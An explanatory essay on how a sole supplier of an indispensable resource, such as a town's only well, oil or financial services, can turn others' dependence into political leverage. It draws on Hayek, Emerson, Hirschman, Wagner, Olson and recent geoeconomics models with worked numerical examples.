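# How control of an indispensable resource can become political power

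## What makes a resource indispensable, and what counts as political dominance?

An indispensable resource is a good or service whose loss would seriously harm its users before they could replace it. Water, fuel, electricity, grain and certain minerals have all been indispensable somewhere. A sole supplier is one firm, state or tightly coordinated group that controls all or nearly all of the supply available to a given user. Economists routinely study how such a supplier can affect prices. It is harder to determine whether the supplier can also decide matters that have little to do with price, such as who holds office, which laws pass or which side a country takes in a war. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have all studied this question, and people now ask it about whoever controls the strongest AI systems.

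Suppose one person owns the only well in a town. The nearest river is two days' walk away, and digging a second well would take three months. If the owner locks the well, people will start dying within days, so they will probably agree to a great deal of what the owner demands before anyone can finish a new one.

How indispensable the well is depends on how much harm its loss would do, how easily the townspeople could switch to something else, and how long the switch would take. Losing the well would clearly do more harm than if the same man shut the only tile works in town, which would just leave people with plainer floors.

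Economists measure how easily users can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when switching is easier. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives two reasons a substitute can be missing. The technology may allow none, or one party may control every input that would work. The paper's example is the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits onto advanced chips. A threat to withhold them from China is effective only as long as China cannot buy or build something close. In the town, nothing can replace water, but it could come from any source, so the owner's power would weaken if a neighbour found a spring.

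Whether a resource is indispensable often depends on whether users can hold out until a replacement is ready. If the town has a cistern with four months' water in it, the well stops being indispensable, even though people need water as much as before and digging a new well takes just as long. This also varies from user to user, since a household with its own full cistern can ignore the well's owner even if the people next door cannot.

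In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek used a spring in an oasis to show when a monopolist becomes coercive. In the passage quoted in a Mises Institute essay, people settled there assuming that water would stay available at a reasonable price. The other sources then dried up, and the settlers had to do whatever the spring's owner demanded or die. Hayek contrasted the owner with a famous painter who will work only for a very high fee. The painter is also a sole supplier but does not coerce anyone. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* reproduces the passage that explains the difference, which is whether the service is "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". Hayek thought coercive monopolies of this kind were exceptional.

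Critics have objected to the test for different reasons. The Mises Institute essay rejects the use of "coercion" to describe an owner's refusal to exchange. The historian Ronald Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, objected to the wording about what a person most values. Suppose a host will invite a guest to a party only if the guest washes all the silver and china, and the guest values social prestige above everything. On Hayek's terms the host is coercing the guest, which looks absurd. Hamowy's example is a good reason to base indispensability on serious harm, not strength of desire. Whether or not the owner of the well wrongs anyone, the townspeople will do things they would otherwise have refused to do, and that is enough to raise the question of power.

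### Setting a price and getting one's way

An owner who can sell water at ten times its cost has market power. The income beyond what it takes to keep the well in use is rent. Clayton and his co-authors complain that modern economists too often treat this as the whole of economic power. They prefer a broader definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. That includes changing a vote as well as paying more for water.

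The most widely used definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Power in this sense comes in degrees, and it can rest on control of a well or command of an army. Stead and Hobbs borrow Weber's wording for AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They separate political, economic, military and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe), and they worry that whoever controls AI infrastructure that governments and industries cannot do without could dictate terms and resist regulation.

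Political dominance is the ability to settle public decisions against the resistance of others, without effective checks. This is a much stronger condition than power in Weber's sense. An owner who gets the council to move a road away from his house has exercised power over one decision. To dominate the town, he would have to choose the mayor, the judge and the tax rate, with no court, election or rival able to undo his choices.

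Market power need not lead to political dominance, since the owner may want only money. The total he can demand, in money and obedience together, is also limited, because people will comply only while complying is better for them than losing the water. Clayton and colleagues make this limit the centre of their theory. An owner who already charges nearly all that the townspeople can bear can demand little obedience on top of it, though he can spend the proceeds on influence later. Political demands are also harder to enforce than prices, because a household pays when it collects its water, while a council that changes a law under pressure can change it back once the cisterns are full. The owner also depends on the town, first of all for its willingness to treat the well as his.

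### Power as the other side's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson started from that last point in his theory of power, *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He thought that power belongs to the relation between people or groups, and that it was a mistake to treat it as something one of them simply has. X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so "X is powerful" means nothing unless we specify over whom.

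He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A can potentially overcome. What allows A to overcome it is B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls as those things become available elsewhere, counting the cost of getting them there. Emerson did not say how the two combine, which he took to be a question for observation. Since each side usually wants something from the other, he wrote two equations:

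P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The difference between the two is A's power advantage. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the town's dependence on the owner is 9 and the owner's dependence on the town is 4. The owner then has an advantage of 5. If both were 9, the advantage would be zero, but each side could still make the other do a good deal.

Emerson expected lopsided relations to be unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party then has reason to change things. His scheme allows exactly four kinds of change. Two of them bring down the 9:

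- The townspeople can want less of what the owner sells, for instance by giving up thirsty crops.
- They can find other sources: a second well, a pipeline, a water seller from the next valley.

The other two push up the 4:

- They can give the owner something he comes to value and can get only from them. Emerson had status in mind, which is cheap to give and which many people prize.
- They can combine. If the households act as one, an owner who wants customers, workers or company has to deal with all of them or go without.

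Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. The townspeople might come to think it proper for the owner to choose the mayor. They would then stop resisting, but they would depend on him as much as ever and would be exposed to his next demand. This makes political dominance hard to identify in the historical record, because a quiet town may be free or may have got used to its dependence.

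Emerson also uses combination to explain how authority differs from raw power. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean orders the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty sides with the professor. A supplier who holds public office under those conditions has limited authority. The supplier would be dominant only if nobody could form an opposing coalition, or if that coalition would lose.

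The equations in Emerson's theory are a premise, so they cannot show that a supplier will get its way. The testable part is the claim about what raises and lowers dependence, and Emerson's evidence for it was small in scale. In two experiments he reported, group members conformed more the more they had invested in the group, and less the more other groups accepted them. Most of his illustrations involve playmates and courting couples, though his example of monopoly is a loan agent dealing with many home builders. He meant the theory to apply to communities and nations, and he named oil among the things that one party might control, but other evidence is needed to show whether states and large firms behave this way. He also did not estimate how fast the balancing happens, which would be the main concern for a town with three days' water.

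### Trade that benefits both sides and binds one

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1945) had already worked out a version of the argument for countries. He wrote the book in 1941–42 with Germany's prewar economic pressure on its smaller neighbours in mind.

Suppose a small country and a large one each sell the other goods worth 10 billion a year, and both gain from the trade. The small country's total exports are worth 20 billion and the large country's 1,000 billion. If the exchange stops, the small country loses half its foreign sales and the large one loses a hundredth. The losses in imports are similar if each country's trade roughly balances. The large country has little to lose by stopping, so it can threaten to do so. The threat is more frightening the more the small country has gained from the trade, so mutual benefit does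 not protect the small country.

Hirschman was partly answering Adam Smith. According to Clayton and colleagues, Smith knew that trade could make one country politically dependent on another, but blamed this on the restrictions and privileges of his day. He thought that under free trade, commerce would run "in a great number of small channels" and no single interruption would matter much. Hirschman agreed that trade is not zero-sum, but thought imbalances of power would persist under free trade, because differences in the size of countries and in what they trade are enough to create them.

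The economist Barry Eichengreen's recent column, *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, separates two mechanisms in the book. The "influence effect" is the one just described, in which a dominant state gains power over partners that would lose more than it would if trade stopped. Through the "supply effect", a state uses trade to build stockpiles and shift its dealings toward reliable partners, so that others have less power over it. Eichengreen expects states targeted through the influence effect to respond with the supply effect, and cites the countries now stockpiling rare earths and trying to make more of their own semiconductors. This is Emerson's search for other sources, carried out by states. Eichengreen also observes that nobody has to plan the imbalance. Nazi Germany arranged its trade to create dependence, whereas the Trump administration inherited a huge market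 and a technological lead and used them in much the same way.

### Counting the channels

Smith's "great number of small channels" suggests something to measure, and Hirschman devised an index for it. Economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

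30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A market with very many small sellers scores close to 0, and the town with one well scores 100², or 10,000. American competition authorities generally regard a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large suppliers extra weight. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) compares two industries in which the four biggest firms hold 80 percent of the market. In the first, one firm has 50 percent of sales, three have 10 percent each and twenty have 1 percent each. In the second, the top four firms have 20 percent each. The first industry's HHI is 2,820. The second's is 1,620 if twenty firms with 1 percent each make up the rest of the market.

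Hirschman used his version of the concentration index, the square root of the modern one, to measure how far small or weak countries relied on one or a few big markets and sources of supply. Orris Herfindahl reinvented the index in 1950 for a dissertation on the American steel industry, and most economists have since applied it to firms.

Hirschman's original use of the index, to measure how concentrated a country's trade is among its partners, is a better guide to dependence than the concentration of the world market. The two can give opposite answers. If ten gas exporters each have a tenth of the world market, the world HHI is 1,000, which would worry few regulators. But a country that gets all its imported gas through a pipeline from one of them has an import HHI of 10,000. Even the import HHI doesn't measure how badly users need the resource or how soon they could replace it. A famous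 painter, for example, has 100 percent of the market in his own portraits, but buyers can do without them.

### From dependence to dominance

A supplier on whom people depend could try to turn that dependence into political power by several routes, which can run together:

- It can bargain over access, keeping the supply going in return for concessions. How large these can be is partly a matter of arithmetic.
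- It can spend its rents on influence, through campaign money, lobbying, newspapers or jobs. This can work even if nobody fears a cut-off.
- It can capture its regulator, so that the officials who oversee the industry come to serve it rather than the public.
- It can threaten to stop supply when a court or government tries to restrain it. Officials may also hold back without hearing any threat, simply because they fear a stoppage. Political scientists call that structural power.
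- If the supplier is itself the government, it can live on resource revenue and have less need of its people's consent to taxes. A state that does this is a rentier state.

The routes lead to power over different people. A government that presses a foreign country through trade is dealing with people it cannot tax, police or legislate for, and who have no vote or court to restrain it. It can hope for a concession, such as a vote at the United Nations, a change of alliance or a withdrawn complaint. A company that presses its own government is in nearly the reverse position, because the officials it presses can fine it, break it up or seize the well. Capturing a regulator matters most at home, and the rentier's independence from taxpayers is domestic by definition. Bargaining, bought influence and cut-offs can work at home or abroad. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the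 other. A ruler with oil money may face no serious opposition at home and still have no power over a foreign buyer who can choose among ten other sellers.

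## How much can a sole supplier demand from those who depend on it?

Suppose a household in a town with one well values its life there at 100 units a month after paying for water. If the well's owner cut it off, it would have to cart water from the river, and its life would be worth 40. The owner can therefore demand favors, such as voting for his brother and mending his roof, that leave the household worse off by up to 60 units a month. If he demanded more, the household would be better off carting water.

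Economists call the rule behind this a participation constraint. The user gives in only if

value with the supply − cost of complying ≥ value without the supply

The value a user gets with the supply is its inside option, and the best it can do after refusing the supplier's demands is its outside option. The gap between them is the supplier's leverage, which limits what it can demand. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a model of economic pressure on this constraint. The supplier is a powerful country, called a hegemon, and the users are foreign firms. The hegemon can only tell them to comply or lose access. A payment, a promise to stop buying from a rival and a political favour all count as costs of complying, so in the household's case they would all come out of the same 60.

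The gap is the most the supplier can get. In the model, the supplier makes one final offer, and users believe its threat to cut them off. That is reasonable for a small firm, since the supplier loses almost nothing by excluding it. A large customer can bargain the demand down, because cutting it off would also hurt the supplier badly. The model also assumes that users have time to rearrange their purchases, though not to build a new financial system, so it probably understates the supplier's leverage in the first weeks.

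If the owner takes the whole 60, the household ends up with 40, the same as if it had refused. A better well would not help the household, because the owner would take the added value too. A cistern that raised what the household could get by refusing to 70 would leave it 30 better off and cut the most the owner could take to 30. Users who expect a supplier to take as much as it can therefore have good reason to maintain their alternatives, while the supplier benefits from making those alternatives worse.

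### Making the alternatives worse

A supplier can make other countries more dependent on it by selling cheaply. Textbooks advise a large exporter to hold back sales and push up the price, but Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon may do better by subsidising its exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building factories of their own. They think this could make sense for China's manufacturers. If the imports stop, a country whose own industry never reached an efficient size has only a poor substitute.

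A supplier can also demand that users give up a rival's technology. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes a small model of this, motivated by American pressure on European firms to drop telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The following example uses invented numbers but follows the model's steps. Each firm in a small country earns 30 from the supplier's input and 20 from a rival technology, which works better the more firms use it.

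1. The hegemon can make demands that cost a firm up to 30. It tells each firm to drop the rival technology, which costs the firm 20, and to pay 10 in money.
2. Once every firm has dropped it, the technology is worth only 12 to a firm that thinks of going back.
3. Refusing the hegemon now gets a firm 12, where it used to get 20. The hegemon can raise the payment to 18.

Each firm starts with 50 and ends with 12. It loses 38, more than the 30 the threat put at risk, because no firm considers how its own surrender affects the others.

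If the government bargained for all the firms together, it could refuse and keep the technology in general use, at 20 a firm. The hegemon could then get no more than 10 in money on top of the ban. Emerson recommended that weaker parties combine in this way. But a government is a single target that can be threatened through one industry and told to change another. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon prefers to press the government when the firms it can hurt are not the ones whose behaviour it wants to change, and to press firms directly when the technology depends heavily on wide use.

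### Why the last few points of market share matter most

How bad the outside option is depends on what else users can buy. Take a basket of inputs that can partly stand in for one another, such as payment services from several countries. Let s be the elasticity of substitution within the basket, with s above 1, and let x be the share of spending on the basket that goes to the supplier making the threat. In the standard formula, the cost of a unit of the basket is a sum with one term for each source, raised to the power −1/(s−1), and each source's share of the sum equals its share of spending. Losing the supplier leaves 1−x of the sum. The cost of the basket is therefore multiplied by

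(1−x)^(−1/(s−1))

If the elasticity of substitution, s, is 3, losing a supplier that provides 95 percent of the basket multiplies the basket's cost by 0.05^(−1/2), or about 4.5.

The effect on a user's total cost depends on the basket's share of that cost and on whether other inputs can replace it. Suppose the basket makes up 5 percent of total cost. If users can partly replace it, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, total cost is multiplied by the basket's cost multiplier raised to the power 0.05. If they need a fixed amount of it, the percentage increase in total cost is 5 percent of the percentage increase in the basket's cost.

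| Supplier's share of the basket | Basket's cost multiplied by | Rise in total cost, basket partly replaceable | Rise in total cost, basket not replaceable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 85% | 2.6 | 4.9% | 8% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.8% | 17% |
| 99% | 10 | 12.2% | 45% |

In the third column, the supplier's first 50 points of market share are worth 1.7 percent of the user's costs, and the four points from 95 to 99 are worth another 4.4 percent. Each time the amount everyone else supplies halves, the basket's cost rises by 41 percent, so moving from 98 to 99 percent of the market raises it by the same proportion as moving from 50 to 75.

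A supplier whose share of the basket falls from 95 to 85 percent loses more than a third of its leverage if the basket is partly replaceable, and more than half if it is not. A rival that takes those ten points, and so holds 15 percent of the basket, gains less leverage than the first supplier lost. It could raise the user's costs by only about 0.4 percent.

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that if China provided 10 percent of the world's financial services, a medium-sized economy could use that alternative to withstand much of the pressure from the United States. Most of the damage to American leverage would come as China's share rose from 1 to 10 percent. The essay criticises a common view in Washington that American financial power is safe because China has only a very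 small share and would still be far behind with 10 percent.

The calculation assumes constant prices, which is fair when one fairly small country switches to the alternative. But if the dominant supplier cut off everybody at once, a rival with a tenth of the market could not supply them all at the old price, so a small alternative protects a user the supplier has singled out much better than it protects the whole market.

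The elasticity of substitution matters as much as the supplier's share. Clayton and colleagues set it at 6 among foreign sources of goods and non-financial services, so losing 95 percent of that basket would multiply its cost by about 1.8. For finance they set it at 1.78, which raises the multiplier to about 47. As the elasticity falls towards 1, the multiplier grows without limit, and even a supplier with a modest share can stop production.

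### What the estimates show

To apply the theory to real countries, Clayton and colleagues measure a hegemon's power by the profits that firms in the target country would lose if it withheld its inputs. In outline:

power = β/(1−β) × log(cost without the supplier ÷ cost with it)

The parameter β describes how fast output grows as a firm adds inputs. With β set at 0.8, the fraction in front is 4, so a small percentage rise in costs cuts profits by about four times that percentage. The 7.8 percent rise in the table above would cut profits by about 26 percent. The full version also counts what each country makes at home, which a foreign supplier cannot withhold. This is why big economies come out as hard to threaten.

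These are some of their results for 2019. The units are log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small.

| Who threatens whom | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Mexico | 10.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| United States, Britain | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| United States, China | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| China, Vietnam | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
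| China, United States | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| United States and allies, United Arab Emirates | 10.6 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| United States and allies, China | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Nearly all of China's leverage comes from manufacturing. The United States gets a surprising amount of its leverage from finance, even though the average country devotes only about 5 percent of its spending to financial services and buys only 17 percent of those abroad. This is because the United States and its allies supply, on average, 78 percent of the financial services that countries buy abroad, and substitutes are poor.

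Most of the estimated losses of profit are modest, and they are smaller still as shares of national income. In one version of the model, profits are a fifth of income, so Mexico's loss would be a little under 3 percent of its income. A threat of that size is serious, but no government would give up its independence to avoid it. The main estimates group together everything except finance, so they may hide greater dependence on particular products. On the other hand, American financial leverage would shrink quickly if the elasticity for finance were 3, and economists have only rough estimates of that elasticity.

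Russia's case shows how the theory works and how weak the data can be. After its 2014 invasion of Crimea, Russia built its own payment messaging system and turned towards other suppliers. In the data series Clayton and colleagues prefer, the American-led group's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and the group's financial power over Russia roughly halved. By the formula, the smaller share alone would have cut that power by about a third, and the rest of the drop came from Russia spending less on foreign finance. But other ways of counting give different results, and in one the group's share hardly changes. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

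These numbers are all estimates of harm, not of concessions, which are hard to observe because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The three economists therefore had language models read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives talk about threats as well as actual measures. They report in the IMF essay that Western firms mostly described complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms described doing more research of their own. Both responses fit the theory, though the evidence comes from what companies chose to tell investors.

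### Threats that work together

Suppliers acting together can threaten far more than they can separately. Suppose two suppliers each have 47.5 percent of the basket in the worked example. If one withholds its share, the user's total cost rises by about 1.6 percent. If both do, it rises by 7.8 percent, more than twice the sum of the two separate increases, because each supplier is the other's best substitute. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of natural gas, where control of one variety is a weak threat and control of all of them is a very strong one.

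This is why allies matter so much in the estimates. The United States could reduce the profits of Singapore's firms by 2.1 log points if it withheld finance on its own, and by 13.6 if its allies joined in. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, is a Belgian cooperative, so Washington needs other governments' help to make full use of it.

A supplier can also combine threats over unrelated goods. Suppose a government borrows from a foreign state and also buys machinery there. If the only penalty for default is the loss of future loans, worth 10 to the borrower, no sensible lender will let it owe much more than 10. If default would also end the machinery trade, worth 25, the borrower has 35 to lose, so the lender can safely lend it more. The harsher threat therefore makes the borrower better off, and the lender can ask for something in return, such as diplomatic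 support, up to the value of the extra credit.

Clayton and colleagues read China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of official lending abroad, as a case of a hegemon gaining leverage by combining threats. They prove that a hegemon never loses by combining every threat it can, because it can still offer the same terms with a stronger penalty behind them. The leverage comes from the service of enforcing promises that the borrower could not otherwise make credible. A borrower that rejects the package can go back to separate dealings, so the lender can demand no more than the value the package adds.

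### When a cheap input is a strong threat

A supplier of something cheap can still have a lot of power, because the price of an input is no guide to the harm of losing it. If an input accounts for a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the product by about a tenth of one percent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general rule that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. The metal gallium is a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it, so it could become much more expensive without noticeably changing the price of a chip. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make those chips at all.

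Control of a cheap input gives a supplier leverage only when the remaining sources are very poor substitutes or there are almost none. Suppose a basket of inputs makes up a thousandth of total cost and nothing outside it can replace it. If the elasticity of substitution within the basket is 3, losing a supplier that provides 95 percent of it raises total cost by only about a third of one percent. If the elasticity is 1.2, the same loss multiplies the basket's cost by 3.2 million, which in practice means that production stops.

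In a note on how loosely governments use the word "strategic", Clayton and colleagues repeat the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's joke that even a button could count, because a soldier without one has to hold up his trousers and can't use his weapon. Buttons are not strategic by Clayton and colleagues' test, because an army can buy them from almost anyone or use string instead.

An input's low price also matters for politics because it leaves the supplier more to demand. A firm that pays 1 for an input it would pay 1,000 to keep would be 999 worse off without it, so the supplier could still demand concessions worth up to that amount.

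### What if the supplier has already taken it all in the price?

A supplier that already charges as much as users will pay can get a political concession only by lowering its price. In 1988 the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that writers on economic dependence had missed this. Suppose a user gains 40 from the supply, compared with its next best option, and the supplier sets a price that takes all 40. If the supplier then asks for a political concession that would make the user 15 worse off, the user will refuse, because it would be better off without the supply. To get the concession, the supplier would have to lower its price by 15, which is worth doing only if it values the concession at more than 15.

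The supplier has to buy its influence. Anyone else with 15 to spend could make the same offer, including someone the user does not depend on.

The argument in Wagner's paper, *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), holds even if the supplier doesn't take everything. If the two sides split the 40 evenly, the user keeps 20, which would cover the concession, but the split already reflects how badly each side needs a deal. A supplier strong enough to extract another 15 would have taken it in money. Wagner concluded that dependence yields political influence only when exchanging money for concessions leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the money alone. Whether that condition holds does not depend on how lopsided the dependence is.

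In the 1930s, Germany paid its eastern neighbours more than world prices for their exports, which looks a lot like paying for influence. Hirschman, who had this case in mind, accepted that such subsidies could buy influence but insisted that they were not necessary for gaining it.

The accounting in the objection is sound, and the participation constraint implies the same limit on the total. It still leaves a supplier several openings:

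- The concession may cost the user little and be worth a great deal to the supplier. If a vote at the United Nations costs a government 2 and the supplier values it at 20, the supplier can cut its price by 2 and come out well ahead. This meets Wagner's own condition, and it is probably common in diplomacy, where governments often care little about questions that matter enormously to someone else.
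- The supplier may be unable to collect its leverage in money. A regulator may cap the price, or an old contract may have fixed it before the user became dependent. Political demands then cost the supplier nothing in lost revenue.
- The sudden loss of a supply may do more harm than its ordinary price suggests. Wagner conceded this for oil, especially where governments ration what is left.
- Those who make the concession may not bear its full cost. In the telecoms example, a firm that came to the decision after the others had given in counted the rival technology as worth 12, although its general use had been worth 20 to each firm. The hegemon had to overcome only the smaller figure.

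An appendix to *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* works out what a supplier should charge if it also wants political concessions. Suppose each unit costs 1 to produce and an ordinary monopolist would charge 2. The best price then depends on r, the value of a concession to the supplier divided by its cost to the user. With one convenient choice of the model's other numbers, the price is

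1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5r)

If the concession is worth as much to the supplier as it costs the user, r is 1 and the supplier sells at cost. If it is worth three times as much, the price is 0.5, and the supplier loses money on every unit. In suitable units, the user's gain from trade is 10 at the monopoly price and 40 at a price of 0.5. The supplier takes all 40 in concessions, which it values at 120. It loses 40 on its sales, leaving a net gain of 80. At the monopoly price, it would have made 5 in profit and received concessions worth 30, for a total of 35.

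This is Wagner's exchange of money for influence, and it means that a suspiciously low price can be a sign of political ambition. But Wagner went too far when he wrote in a note that a large state that set its tariff for the greatest economic gain would have no political leverage left from its trade. In the model, the user still gains 10 from trade at the monopoly price, because the first units it buys are worth more to it than the price. By threatening to withhold the whole supply, the supplier can turn that gain into concessions without cutting the price. It would have no leverage only if it took each user's entire gain, which a single price for all units rarely does.

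### Why a supplier may want to tie its own hands

Users can often foresee a sole supplier's demands before they come to depend on it. Suppose a country can build its own payment system, worth 60 to it, or join the hegemon's better one, worth 100. If it joins, its own system withers, and leaving later would give it only 40. A hegemon with no limit on its demands would then take everything above that 40. The country does better to stay out and keep its 60, and the hegemon gets nothing. Clayton and colleagues find that, in the simplest version of their model, every country reasons this way and bans the hegemon's service.

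Now suppose the hegemon can bind itself to take no more than a fifth of the 100. The country joins and keeps 80, and the hegemon gets 20. Both are better off than before. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a hegemon gains by committing to a small enough share, because the promise keeps users from cutting their ties. They interpret the postwar trade and financial institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, partly as rules that made it safer to depend on the United States.

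Without such a promise, countries may start to leave a shared system. Each departure makes the system less useful to those who remain, so more of them leave, and all of them can end up poorer than if nobody had been able to coerce anyone. This result comes from a model, and historians could dispute the reading of the postwar institutions. But the argument gives a dominant supplier a reason other than benevolence to behave well.

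The difficulty is making the promise binding. The supplier wants users to believe it before they commit, but once they have let their alternatives decay, the supplier would gain by breaking it, at least until they could rebuild. In the payment example, the country that accepted the offer of 80 can be pushed down to 40 if the rules fail, 20 less than if it had stayed out. A cautious user would therefore want to know who could enforce the promise, and might keep part of its own system running even at some cost.

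## Can a dominant supplier buy political influence with its profits?

Profits from an indispensable resource give the owner a political advantage only if he has more to spend than other people, or more reason to spend it. The owner of a town's only well can spend part of his profit on a friendly candidate for mayor, but a rich brewer could back the same candidate.

A sole supplier has more reason to spend money on political influence than one of several suppliers does. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose a law against bringing in water from the next valley would be worth 100 to the town's well owners, and getting it passed would cost 20. If ten owners share the business equally, each gains 10 from the law, whoever pays for it. None of them will spend 20 to gain 10, and each would like the other nine to pay, which is known as the free-rider problem. A man who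 owns the only well gains the whole 100, so he pays the 20 himself.

The owner's opponents have the same problem, but worse. If the law costs each of a thousand households 0.15 a year, together they lose 150, more than the owner gains. But each household loses too little to spend an evening fighting the law.

Ten owners could overcome free riding by forming an association, but they would still have less to lobby for than a single owner, because they would compete away part of whatever they won. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) models two firms that can pay officials for a favourable rule, such as a tax on a competing import. The rule raises the price that customers will pay for the firms' product, and officials want more money for a bigger favour because it does the public more harm. With numbers chosen for convenience, two separate firms get a favour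 of size 2.9 and pay officials 8.2 in total. If they merge, they get a favour of size 3.3 and pay 11.1. The firms in this model already coordinate their lobbying perfectly before they merge, so the increase comes entirely from the end of competition between them.

The result depends on both firms wanting the same rule. If a market leader lobbies for a regulation and its challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them removes their reason to oppose each other, and total lobbying may fall.

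### Money that protects its own source

A supplier that wins a favourable rule earns more, and can spend the extra on keeping the rule. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He thinks market power increases both the ability to gain political power and the need for it. A dominant firm has money, and officials can believe its promises because they expect it to be around for years. It also has more to fear, because others have more reason to take away a very profitable position.

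One example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with the East in 1600. It lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for one renewal, won others through lobbying and bribery, and kept some part of the monopoly for 233 years.

Zingales does not think the circle is inevitable. He says it depends on factors such as the courts, the press, campaign finance law and public beliefs about business, and that American reformers interrupted it early in the twentieth century. They banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914. Spending figures fit this account. Presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s cost about three times as much, relative to national income, as typical campaigns since. But his essay relies on cases, many of which he chose because business won. To find out how often companies can buy influence,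 we need to know what officials charge for it.

### What officials charge

The standard model comes from the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who published it in 1994 to explain tariffs. Their government cares about the welfare of the public and about contributions from organised interests. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, write its aim as

β × public welfare + (1 − β) × contributions

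where β is a number between 0 and 1. Lobbies offer money for policies, and the government picks the policy that gives it the highest total.

The water law gives the owner 100 and costs the households 150, so public welfare, which includes the owner's gain, falls by 50. Officials will pass the law if the owner's payment, multiplied by 1 − β, is at least 50 times β. If β is 0.5, a payment of 50 is enough, and the owner will pay it because the law is worth 100 to him. If β is 0.98, officials require 2,450, so he won't pay.

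Goldberg and Maggi estimated β from the quotas and other non-tariff barriers that protected 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. Their estimate was about 0.98, with a range of 0.97 to 0.99. At 0.98, officials would want 49 dollars in contributions for every dollar of harm to public welfare. They still rejected the idea that the government cared only about welfare, because industries organised to lobby had a different pattern of protection from the others, roughly as the model predicts.

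They inferred the weight officials gave to the public's welfare from how little protection there was, not from seeing officials turn money down. On average, barriers covered only 13 percent of an industry's imports. If officials kept barriers low for some other reason, such as fear of retaliation abroad, that would still be counted as concern for the public. The same estimates imply that lobbies represented 84 to 88 percent of the population, which is hard to believe, although the margin of error on that figure is very wide.

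Even taken at face value, a weight of 0.98 protects users less than it seems to. Suppose another law gives the owner 100 and costs the households 101. Public welfare falls by only 1, so officials would accept 49 to pass it, and the owner would pay. The model adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it doesn't matter who loses. Officials this public-spirited will refuse to do a lot of damage for a small gain, but they will move a great deal of money from users to a supplier if total welfare falls only slightly. The households could defend themselves by organising and making their own offer, which Olson expected them to find difficult.

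### Why officials may not want a supplier to get too strong

In Grossman and Helpman's model, officials sell one policy at a time. Officials who expect to deal with the same firm for years must also consider whether it will keep needing them. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2021) models this longer relationship. Two firms compete, and one has better technology. A self-interested policymaker can set a technical standard that only the leading firm meets, which shuts its rival out of the market. In return, the leading firm pays the policymaker a fixed share of what the protection is worth.

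Here is an example with invented numbers. The rival's cost is 6 a unit, and the leader's cost falls as it invests.

| Leader's unit cost | Profit with the rival shut out | Profit against the rival | Value of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.25 | 7.11 | 5.14 |
| 3 | 20.25 | 16.00 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 30.25 | 28.44 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 0 |

As the leader moves down the table, it gets richer but protection is worth less to it. If the policymaker takes half the value of protection, the policymaker's income falls from about 2.6 to 0.9 and then to zero. The policymaker therefore has a reason to drop the protection once the leader gets too far ahead, so that the rival can catch up and protection becomes valuable again. The leader expects this and stops investing just before that point. The industry ends up with a protected monopolist and stagnant technology, which is often worse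 than it would have been if the policymaker had promised to protect the leader forever.

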